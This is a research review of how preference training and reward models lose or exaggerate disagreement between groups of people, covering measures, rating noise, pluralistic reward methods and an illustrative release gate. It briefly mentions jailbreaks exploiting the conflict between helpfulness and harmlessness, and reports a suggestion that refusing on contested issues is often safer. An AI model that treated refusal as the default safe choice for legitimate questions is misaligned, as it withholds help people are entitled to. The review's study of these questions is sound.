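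Chae and colleagues found a similar result when they compared prompting methods. They simulated people with four models and two surveys, which gave eight comparisons. The method with the most detailed personas diverged least from people's answers in six of these, but its CDP was only 14–59%. Telling a model only which country it came from produced a CDP of 184–501%. The detailed personas may have caused some of the flattening, because their attributes came from the same list for every country.

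The imaginary models show how far the choice of measure can change the verdict. Here a perfect model is one that predicts all four groups exactly:

| Measure | Perfect model | Flattened | Exaggerated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between-group variance ratio | 1 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Demographic Sensitivity | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| Ratio of distances between group medians | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
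| CDP | 100% | 3% | 425% | 100% |
| Average Wasserstein distance from people | 0 | 0.165 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence from people | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The two measures of error rank the flattened and exaggerated models in opposite orders. On a yes-or-no question, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the predicted and real shares, and the exaggerated model's predictions are slightly closer to the real shares on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises the exaggerated model's predictions of 0% and 100% more heavily, because they rule out answers that real people gave. That makes the divergence better at detecting lost minority opinions, at least when the answers have no order. CDP is sensitive to extremes in the same way, which is why it rises to 425% when the variance ratio is 2.9.

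CDP gives the reversed model the same score as a perfect one. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that two countries could swap positions without changing CDP, and they suggest adding a Wasserstein distance or a rank correlation.

A small distance can also hide the complete loss of an opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Moving only a tenth of the answers would make the two distributions match, yet the model predicts that nobody chooses an answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how a model treats uncommon answers alongside any overall distance.

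### Disagreement or measurement error?

People's own variance is an uncertain target, because they don't always give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements behind RLHF may not be real preferences, and propose splitting the variance of ratings accordingly:

variance of ratings = artefact variance + preference variance

Artefact variance comes from how researchers ask the question, from inattention, or from people having no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest estimating it from inconsistencies in each person's ratings, and treating differences between people who answer consistently as preference variance. They don't calculate either kind of variance.

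The calculation would be simple if everyone rated the same responses twice and their errors on the two occasions were independent:

artefact variance = ½ · average of (first rating − second rating)²

Suppose that ratings on a 100-point scale have a variance of 600, and that the average squared difference between a person's two ratings is 400. The artefact variance is half of that average, or 200, which leaves a preference variance of 400. A model with a variance of 400 would match all of the stable disagreement, even though its variance ratio of 0.67 would look like flattening.

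On a rating scale, random errors that average out to zero increase the variance within groups but don't change the groups' true averages. On a yes-or-no question, random errors move every group's approval rate towards 50%. If one answer in ten were the opposite of what the person thought, approval in the four groups would appear to be 26%, 42%, 58% and 74%, and the between-group variance would fall from 0.05 to 0.032. A model that predicted everyone's real views would then have a between-group ratio of 1.6 and seem to exaggerate the differences between groups.

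Few preference datasets contain repeated ratings. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to identical prompts. The average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are consistent or how large the artefact variance is. PRISM participants also rated several responses to their opening prompt together, so the same reply might have scored lower beside a better one.

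The wording of a question can also change people's answers. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of the comparisons, a person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

Such inconsistency doesn't necessarily cancel out when averaged over many people. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, and excluding the less consistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. Demographics explained little about who was inconsistent, so an audit by age or gender might not reveal the change.

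Detecting each kind of artefact requires a different kind of repetition. Asking the same question later can identify people without a stable opinion, and rewording it can reveal the influence of the wording. If people tend to choose whichever response comes first, they will answer consistently when a comparison is repeated in the same order, so detecting this tendency requires reversing the order. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it, which makes the artefact variance look too small.

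Repeated ratings cannot identify people who consistently understand the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same rating every time, and the difference between them would count as preference variance. So would the difference between people who consistently use only the top of a rating scale and those who use all of it. If such habits are more common in one group, they also increase the between-group variance, and a model that did not reproduce them would appear to have lost a real difference of opinion.

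## Reward models built to keep disagreement, and what they cost

If a variance check shows that a reward model has lost real disagreement, developers can try to build one that keeps more of it by giving each response a range of scores, fitting several reward models, changing the training objective or collecting different data. These methods keep different kinds of diversity, and most require more data or computing, or reduce accuracy.

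### Scores with a spread

A response that everyone finds passable can have the same average score as one that half of them love and half hate. To tell the two apart, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data, such as who was judging, affects how people rate the response.

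They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, which combines two sets of comparisons. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in one set and the response that didn't comply with a harmful request in the other. The reward model wasn't told which instruction the raters had followed, but its distributions reflected the uncertainty where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers) exploit this conflict. Judging responses by the low end of their distributions made the reward model far less likely to prefer a jailbroken answer. The disagreement here came from the raters' instructions, not their backgrounds, so a wide distribution isn't by itself evidence of a difference between groups of people.

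The simplest version assumes that a response's scores follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The model predicts a 60–40 split when the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. Means 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1 give that value, and so do means 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10. Almost all of the spread could also belong to A, or to B. A single comparison provides one percentage, which isn't enough to determine two means and two standard deviations.

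More data solves only part of the problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Their solution is to add two labels, or "anchors", for each response on its own: whether it passes a low bar, τ₁, and whether it passes a high bar, τ₂. The chances of passing the two bars determine both unknowns:

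s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the chances of passing, converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If the low bar is 0 and the high bar is 1, a response that passes the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so people disagree about it more.

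Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on four datasets that have several judgements per comparison. With MultiPref and a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for one with a mean and standard deviation but no anchors, and as high as 82.1% for those with anchors. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the ordinary model trained on MultiPref did best, at 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 or PersonalLLM instead, the best anchored models beat the ordinary model on PPE-P by about two points.

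The anchors in these experiments came from an existing reward model called Skywork or from one of two DeepSeek models acting as a judge, rather than from people. The reward models without anchors in the comparison lacked this extra information, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from modelling the spread. Labels from a single AI judge also contain no information about how people would disagree over a response.

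Even an accurate estimate of the spread in judgements can be used to remove disagreement. Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of several responses, and an independent reward model rated the picks more highly when the responses had been ranked by a low percentile of the score distribution. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a more divisive one has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The divisive response has the higher average, but its tenth percentile is lower, at −1.36 compared with −0.28. Ranking by a low percentile is a sensible precaution against jailbreaks, but applied to essays about a car-free city centre, it would favour essays nobody objects to over ones that divide readers.

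The formula also treats people's scores for A and B as unrelated. The model could record how much people disagree about each essay, but not that the people who like one dislike the other, so it can't recover the variance between residents and commuters.

### A reward model for each group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, keeps the sides separate. Developers fit a reward model r_u to the choices of each group u, then train one policy for whichever group is worst off:

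maximise: (lowest average of r_u(x, y) for any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that reward. If the data have no group labels, it can first cluster annotators by their choices. The separate reward models preserve differences between groups, but each one averages over the members of its group, and everyone receives the same policy.

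Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards from different models, but those rewards have no common scale. Developers have to decide how to align the scales, and that decision affects whom the policy serves.

Mukherjee and colleagues designed an alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, for groups that supply too little data for a reward model of their own. It assumes that groups care about many of the same traits but weight them differently:

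r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B · w_u

Here φ contains the response's features, B is a matrix that turns them into a small number of shared traits learned from everyone's choices, and w_u contains the group's weights. The theoretical bound on a group's error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own share. For a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons, the bound is therefore about ten times smaller. This looks optimistic, since a group's weights can be learned only from its own choices, and if it made no comparisons, any weights would fit the data.

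They tested both methods with invented groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the maths task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted elaborate, Socratic ones, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows how well the trained policies did by the minority's standard:

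| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

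SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for every small minority, but in the maths task MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Sharing traits helps a group with little data, but it may hold back a group with enough data to be modelled separately, especially if that group's main preference conflicts with the majority's. But the maths results are erratic. MaxMin-RLHF did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% one, so differences between individual rows deserve little weight.

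Serving the worst-off group also takes extra data, because the algorithm has to identify that group correctly. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next, so halving Δ multiplies that number by 16.

Clustering annotators doesn't guarantee useful groups either. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 annotators of text summaries into two clusters. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and separate models for each cluster predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would get 50%, so none of the models had learned much about the annotators' preferences.

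### Several reward models without group labels

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without groups altogether. They train a small set of reward models, an "ensemble", whose votes should match people's votes on each pair of responses. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if:

average over pairs of (share of reward models preferring A − share of people preferring A)² ≤ ε

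If 60% of people prefer A to B, three out of five reward models should score A above B. Each reward model trains its own policy. With a small β, three policies will almost always write A and two will almost always write B, so a system that picks a policy at random still writes A about 60% of the time and B about 40%.

Ensembles can also represent preferences that no single set of scores can. In the earlier example with three responses, 60% of people ranked them A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. Two reward models, one for each ranking, weighted 60% and 40%, reproduce all three head-to-head results exactly.

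In theory, a modest number of reward models is enough to represent disagreement. If each model copied the preferences of one of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair of responses would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that small ensembles of this kind exist, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time and trains each to correct the remaining errors.

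They built ensembles of eight reward models from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are scoring models, not people. Ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares more closely than any single model that always backs one side could, and the gains tapered off after about six. That baseline is easy to beat. On a 60–40 pair, a model that always backs the majority is treated as predicting 100%, for a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.41 predicts 60%, for an error of zero. The result therefore shows that ensembles improve on winner-takes-all rankings, but not that they predict disagreement better than the score gaps of a single well-fitted model.

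Some reward models in an ensemble might favour responses that nearly everybody rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but this does little to exclude unpopular models where people are divided. A reward model counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best possible one does. On MultiPref, an average of 37% of annotators oppose the majority's choice, so an outlier would have to disagree with annotators more than 74% of the time. A reward model that always chose the less popular response would disagree with them only 63% of the time, so it would not count as an outlier.

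The method needs several judgements of every comparison, and each additional reward model and policy requires more computation. Developers must also decide how to use the policies. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or merging them into one (Overton pluralism), choosing the policy that fits a user's stated preference (steerable pluralism), or picking a policy at random (distributional pluralism). They add that on highly contested issues a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

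An ensemble doesn't show who disagrees. Like a single score, it can't distinguish a population in which each person is torn from one split into two firm camps, so its individual reward models need not correspond to any real group. Even if the ensemble's votes on pairs of responses match people's votes, the share of reward models that ranks each response first among many may not match the share of people who do.

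### Splitting the KL penalty

Soft preference learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, leaves the reward alone and gives each of the two parts of the KL penalty its own strength:

maximise: average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is higher when its output is more varied. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy writes text that the starting model would find improbable. Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. For two responses, the best policy satisfies:

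π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B))^(β/α) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

With α = 1, the annotators' 60–40 split no longer becomes 98–2, and a small β limits the starting model's influence. With β = 0.1, the trained policy writes A 65% of the time if the starting model writes it 90% of the time, and 49% of the time if the starting model writes it only 1% of the time. Under the ordinary objective with β = 1, the trained policy's figures were 93% and 1.5%.

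Slocum and colleagues tested a version of soft preference learning based on direct preference optimisation by training 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. On hard school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, it solved 10% more than the ordinary method, and it needed only 84 attempts to match the ordinary method's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, the ordinary method did best. Variety helps when one correct attempt out of 128 is enough, but most chatbot users see only one answer.

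For general conversation, the method offered a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the temperature, because it adjusts the probabilities of whole responses rather than one word at a time. Quality still fell as α rose. Values of α between β and 1 worked best, rather than the setting that represents people proportionally. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noisy data are part of the reason, since a policy that reproduces every split also reproduces people's mistakes.

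Soft preference learning keeps the overall split of opinion, which is called distributional pluralism. It can restore the 60–40 split in the output, but it has no information about residents and commuters.

### Equal scores for different groups

FaRM, the method that Li and colleagues propose after their audit, adjusts an existing reward model to give the same score to two answers that a language model wrote for different imagined groups:

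minimise: (1 − λ) · average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, θ is the reward model's parameters, and θ₀ is their original values. The second term discourages large changes from θ₀, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with λ = 0 the ideal reward model would give every response the same score.

| | Gemma 2B, before | After FaRM | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After FaRM |
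|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement disparity (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Mean squared gap between groups' scores | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy on chat (%) | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Accuracy on hard chat comparisons (%) | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Accuracy on safety (%) | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Accuracy on reasoning (%) | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Agreement disparity fell by more than 40% for both reward models, though part of that may reflect the loss of accuracy. The Llama model lost between 12% and 32% of its advantage over guessing, depending on the type of comparison. If its agreement with every group had moved towards 50% by the same proportion, the disparity would have fallen from 5.5 points to between 3.8 and 4.8. It fell to 3.1, so lost accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues say that agreement rose for some groups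 that the original models had served badly and fell slightly for some that they had served well. But they tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which makes the results look better than they would on new data.

Equal scores imply a 50–50 split between the groups' supposed views, whether the real split is 60–40 or 95–5, so they don't record what people think. They can still leave more variety in the output, because the reward doesn't push the policy towards any one view. The policy will then write each view as often as its starting model did, whatever the proportions in any population. Equal scoring also handles factual errors badly. If one imagined group's answer repeats a medical myth, FaRM's objective is to raise that answer's score to match the correct one's.

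### Changing who rates, and how

Developers could also keep the standard training method and change the judgements that go into it. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses were all about gender and came from one pool, which avoids PRISM's problem of different groups asking about different things. Raters gave differing scores on 85% of the responses.

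The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored their outputs. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'.

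These differences show that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but not that some groups give better feedback. Black and conservative participants had seen more emotional awareness in the responses than White and liberal ones. A model trained on their ratings may have learned a different idea of emotional awareness from the one GPT-4o-mini used to score it. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

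The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of raters:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement, chosen arbitrarily | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well, even though an average doesn't record who disagreed or how the ratings were spread. The benefit seems to come from letting a strong minority objection change the label, which averaging allows, unlike a majority vote. The amount of data also differed. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses, so the version trained only on those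 had far fewer examples to learn from.

Finer scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five points, compared with 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. But all of these results concern toxicity. A model can become less toxic while expressing a narrower range of opinions, and the study didn't measure that range.

Better ratings are of little use if the responses being rated are all alike. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models and found much less variation in the models' responses than in people's preferences. If all the candidate answers about the city centre cautiously weigh both sides, a resident who wants the case for closure and a commuter who wants the case against it cannot show that they disagree. None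 of the reward models described above could learn a preference that annotators had no chance to express. The paper contributes a way to sample responses that differ from one another.

### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison has one winner even if the annotator would have been happy with both responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF don't solve this problem, because they can account for different groups and still select one response per prompt. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957 (for the Federation of Malaya) or 1963 (when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore), depending on what the person means.

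Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive matters. For each prompt, three of them each marked the same three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority. On those prompts, a system that kept only the most widely accepted response would have discarded at least one other that a majority found acceptable.

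The 79% figure reflects people's general willingness to accept responses, not hidden agreement about particular ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. However, participants did accept more than one response in 70% of their judgements, which a forced choice would have concealed.

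Chua and colleagues object to group-aware methods but didn't train a reward model to test the objection. An ordinary reward model still scores the less popular response. It gives equally popular responses equal scores, and any loss of diversity comes later, when the optimiser magnifies small differences.

The objection does hold for MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose that residents accept a full closure of the city centre (A) or a closure with exemptions (B), while commuters accept B or no closure (C). A language model that always writes B satisfies both groups. Writing A even occasionally makes commuters worse off, and writing C does the same to residents. With a small β, the model therefore writes almost nothing but B, although half of the population accepts A and the other half accepts C.

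A pairwise calibrated ensemble can fail in the opposite way. Suppose residents rank three responses A, B, C and commuters rank them C, B, A. An ensemble with one reward model for each ranking is perfectly calibrated, but the policy trained on one model produces A and the policy trained on the other produces C. Response B, the only one everybody accepts, never appears unless the developers merge the policies' answers into a compromise.

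Both failures arise because a ranking doesn't show which responses are acceptable. Asking people whether each response is acceptable would provide this information. Acceptability is also one of the two labels that Fang and colleagues had to take from an AI judge. Some datasets already contain enough information for both labels. For instance, setting two cut-off points on PRISM's 100-point ratings would show whether a person thought each response met a low and a high standard, although people who use the slider differently would need different cut-off points.

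## Using a diversity check to decide whether a model is released

Developers who keep more disagreement in a model still have to decide whether it keeps enough. They can decide this with a release gate, which is a test with a threshold set in advance that a model must pass before they deploy it. No developer appears to have published a gate for disagreement between groups, so the one described here is an illustration, and anyone who used it would have to justify their choice of numbers.

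### An illustrative gate

Suppose the city considering a car-free centre wants to test consultation questions on a chatbot before sending them to real people. The chatbot has to answer as residents of each of the city's four districts would, so matching their real opinions is the right aim.

The developer first writes down the claim that when the model answers as a resident of a named district, it says yes as often as adults in that district do. The reference population is every adult in the four districts, and each district counts equally. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also stating how researchers obtained the model's answers. The probability a model gives to the word "yes", the share of its sampled answers that are yes, and the percentage it states when asked can all differ. This check uses sampled answers because those are what the city's planners will see.

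Next, the developer draws 20 yes-or-no questions at random from a larger pool of contested local issues, such as parking charges and late-night licences. The pool excludes requests that a safety rule already covers and questions with a right answer, such as whether exhaust fumes damage the lungs. It includes questions on which the districts agree, because a model that produces false differences between them should fail. The developer has to make these choices before seeing any model's answers, or it could drop the questions its own model gets wrong.

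A random sample of people in each district then answers the same 20 questions, and the developer keeps both the questions and the answers out of the training data. The main statistic is the between-group variance ratio:

ratio = (sum over questions of the model's between-group variance) / (sum over questions of people's between-group variance)

Both sums include a correction for sampling noise. To pass, the model's ratio must lie reliably between 0.8 and 1.25, and its average error must be no more than 5 percentage points for every district. If the questions used a rating scale, the check would also need a limit on the within-group ratio. Yes-or-no questions don't need this limit because each district's share of yes answers determines the variance within it.

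Finally, the developer decides what each result will lead to:

| Confidence interval for the ratio, and errors | Interpretation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All between 0.8 and 1.25, with small errors | The claim holds | Release for this use |
| All below 0.8 | The districts are too alike | Retrain |
| All above 1.25 | The model exaggerates their differences | Retrain |
| Crosses 0.8 or 1.25 | The data can't settle the question | Survey more people before release |
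| Ratio passes, but one district's error is too large | The model misrepresents that district | Retrain, or switch off answers for that district and disclose why |

### Why "no significant difference" is a bad pass rule

If a model passes whenever its ratio doesn't differ significantly from 1, the easiest way for a developer to get it through the check is to survey very few people. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small survey will rarely provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

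Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, reason in this way about 5,000 simulated Americans. They trained a model on these simulated people's preferences and had another language model score, from 0 to 1, how well its answers suited each person. The improvement from training had no significant association with age (p = 0.164) or income (p = 0.258), and Berber and Oğuztüzün conclude that the benefits were distributed equitably across both. They treat education as a source of inequality because its effect was significant, although the coefficient was only 0.0008. The coefficient for age was −0.0003, with about the same standard error as education's. Whether either effect is large enough to matter depends on how much inequality one accepts, and they didn't set a limit.

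Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is outside the acceptable range, and the data have to rule this out. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A model whose true ratio is exactly 0.8 then has about a 5% chance of passing.

Drug regulators use the same range to decide whether a generic medicine delivers about as much of a drug to the bloodstream as the original. The range treats losses and exaggerations alike, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. But its use for drugs doesn't make it the right range for opinions. A variance ratio of 0.8 means the differences between groups are about 11% too small, and a ratio of 1.25 means they are about 12% too large. A city might reasonably accept larger errors than these when trying out questions, but only smaller ones for anything that affects a decision.

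### What 50 and 500 people per group can establish

Suppose that support in the four districts is 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% on every question, and that the developer has sampled so many answers from the model that only the human figures are uncertain. If sampling errors are independent from one question to the next, the two pass rules give these verdicts:

| People per district | Measured ratio | 90% interval | No significant difference | Equivalence |
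|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.79–1.27 | Pass | Fail |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.63–1.02 | Pass | Fail |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.07 | Pass | Pass |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.84–0.97 | Fail | Pass |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.75–0.86 | Fail | Fail |

With 50 people per district, the interval is wider than the acceptable range, so even a perfect model couldn't pass the equivalence test. The significance rule would pass a model that had apparently lost a fifth of the variance. With 500 people, the significance rule rejects a model for a loss that the developer had decided to tolerate. A perfect model would need a little over 200 people per district to have a 90% chance of passing the equivalence test.

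These figures are optimistic for most demographic groups, which differ less than the four districts do. If support in the four groups were 45%, 48%, 52% and 55%, the interval would be slightly too wide for any model to pass, even with 500 people per group. The developer would then need more people or several times as many questions. More questions help less when people's answers are related, as they often are in politics. Someone who opposes parking charges may well oppose the car-free centre too, so an unusual sample would distort both results. Resampling people, with each person's answers kept together, accounts for this.

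The 20 questions are a sample, and the city wants to know about the next question it writes. An interval that reflects only the uncertainty about people supports a claim about those 20 questions. Resampling the questions as well as the people would give a wider interval and a more useful claim.

Requiring a model to pass for several sets of groups makes good models more likely to fail. Suppose the city also wants to test by age, gender and income. If the four tests are independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing each one has only a 66% chance of passing them all. The 5% limit on wrongly passing a model needs no correction, because a model that is out of range on any one test still has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test.

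Repeated attempts make a model more likely to pass by chance. A model whose true ratio is exactly 0.8 has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The developer should therefore use new questions for each attempt, publish the number of attempts, and fix the size of any follow-up survey before seeing the first result.

### A limit on each group's error

The variance ratio can't tell a perfect model from one that swaps the groups' opinions, which is why the gate also limits each district's error. The limit has to be strict enough to require some knowledge of the groups. Predicting 50% for everyone would give an average error of 10 points across the four districts, so a 10-point limit on the overall average would pass a model that couldn't tell them apart. But a 5-point limit can't replace the variance check either:

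| Model's predictions | Error in each district | Between-group variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 50 / 50 / 60% | 5 points | 0.4 |
| 30 / 40 / 60 / 70% | 5 points | 2.0 |

Both models meet the error limit, though the first has lost more than half of the between-group variance and the second has doubled it.

With 50 people per district, sampling noise alone could use up the whole 5-point allowance. With 500, a perfect model would appear to be off by less than 2 points, making a real error easier to detect.

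### Testing the reward model or the policy

A developer could also run a check much earlier, on the reward model. Since a single score has no variance between groups to measure, this check could instead test whether the gaps between scores imply the right pooled preference, and measure how far the reward model's agreement with each group falls short of the best any ranking could achieve.

This check takes little work because people need to judge a fixed set of responses only once. The developer can then score those responses with every new reward model, without training a policy on any of them. If a reward model does badly, the developer can cancel an expensive training run before it starts.

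But the check can't detect what the optimiser does afterwards, which may include turning a 60–40 split into near-unanimity. It would also miss narrowing that has nothing to do with rewards. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues traced, the largest loss of variety came from training them to imitate examples.

A reward model can also fail the check and still produce a policy that suits its users, for instance one that always sets out both sides. Developers should therefore treat the early check as a warning and base the release decision on the trained policy. They should test that policy with the same standing instructions and filters that users will encounter, and test it again if those change.

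### What developers test now

Release gates exist for other risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations before it made Astra models broadly available to its own staff. OpenAI also found that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. That level required stronger safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI paused work that didn't comply.

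The closest published tests for contested opinions measure political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst result for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure covers all responses, few of which are about politics.

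Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as asking for one essay supporting a policy and another opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged other views and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

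Both tests measure whether a model treats political sides alike, not whether it retains people's disagreement. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the car-free centre would do well on Anthropic's test whether the public was split 60–40 or 95–5, and whichever districts were on each side. It would also do well if it ignored a third position, such as closing the centre to cars only at weekends. Neither test compares the responses with the judgements of demographic groups.

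Using models as graders makes these tests quick and consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But consistency doesn't show that the graders are right, and the lower human figure may partly reflect real disagreement about what is fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4.

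A release check could instead use people's own perceptions of a model's answers. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. The check could compare how Democrats and Republicans rate the same answers, although an answer that both find neutral may still omit what some of them think.

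Anthropic was still using its paired prompts a year later. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even-handedness without standing instructions rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, and refusals of political requests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The same part covers a test of demographic stereotypes, in which the right answer is often that the question gives too little information. It doesn't state a score that would have prevented release on either test.

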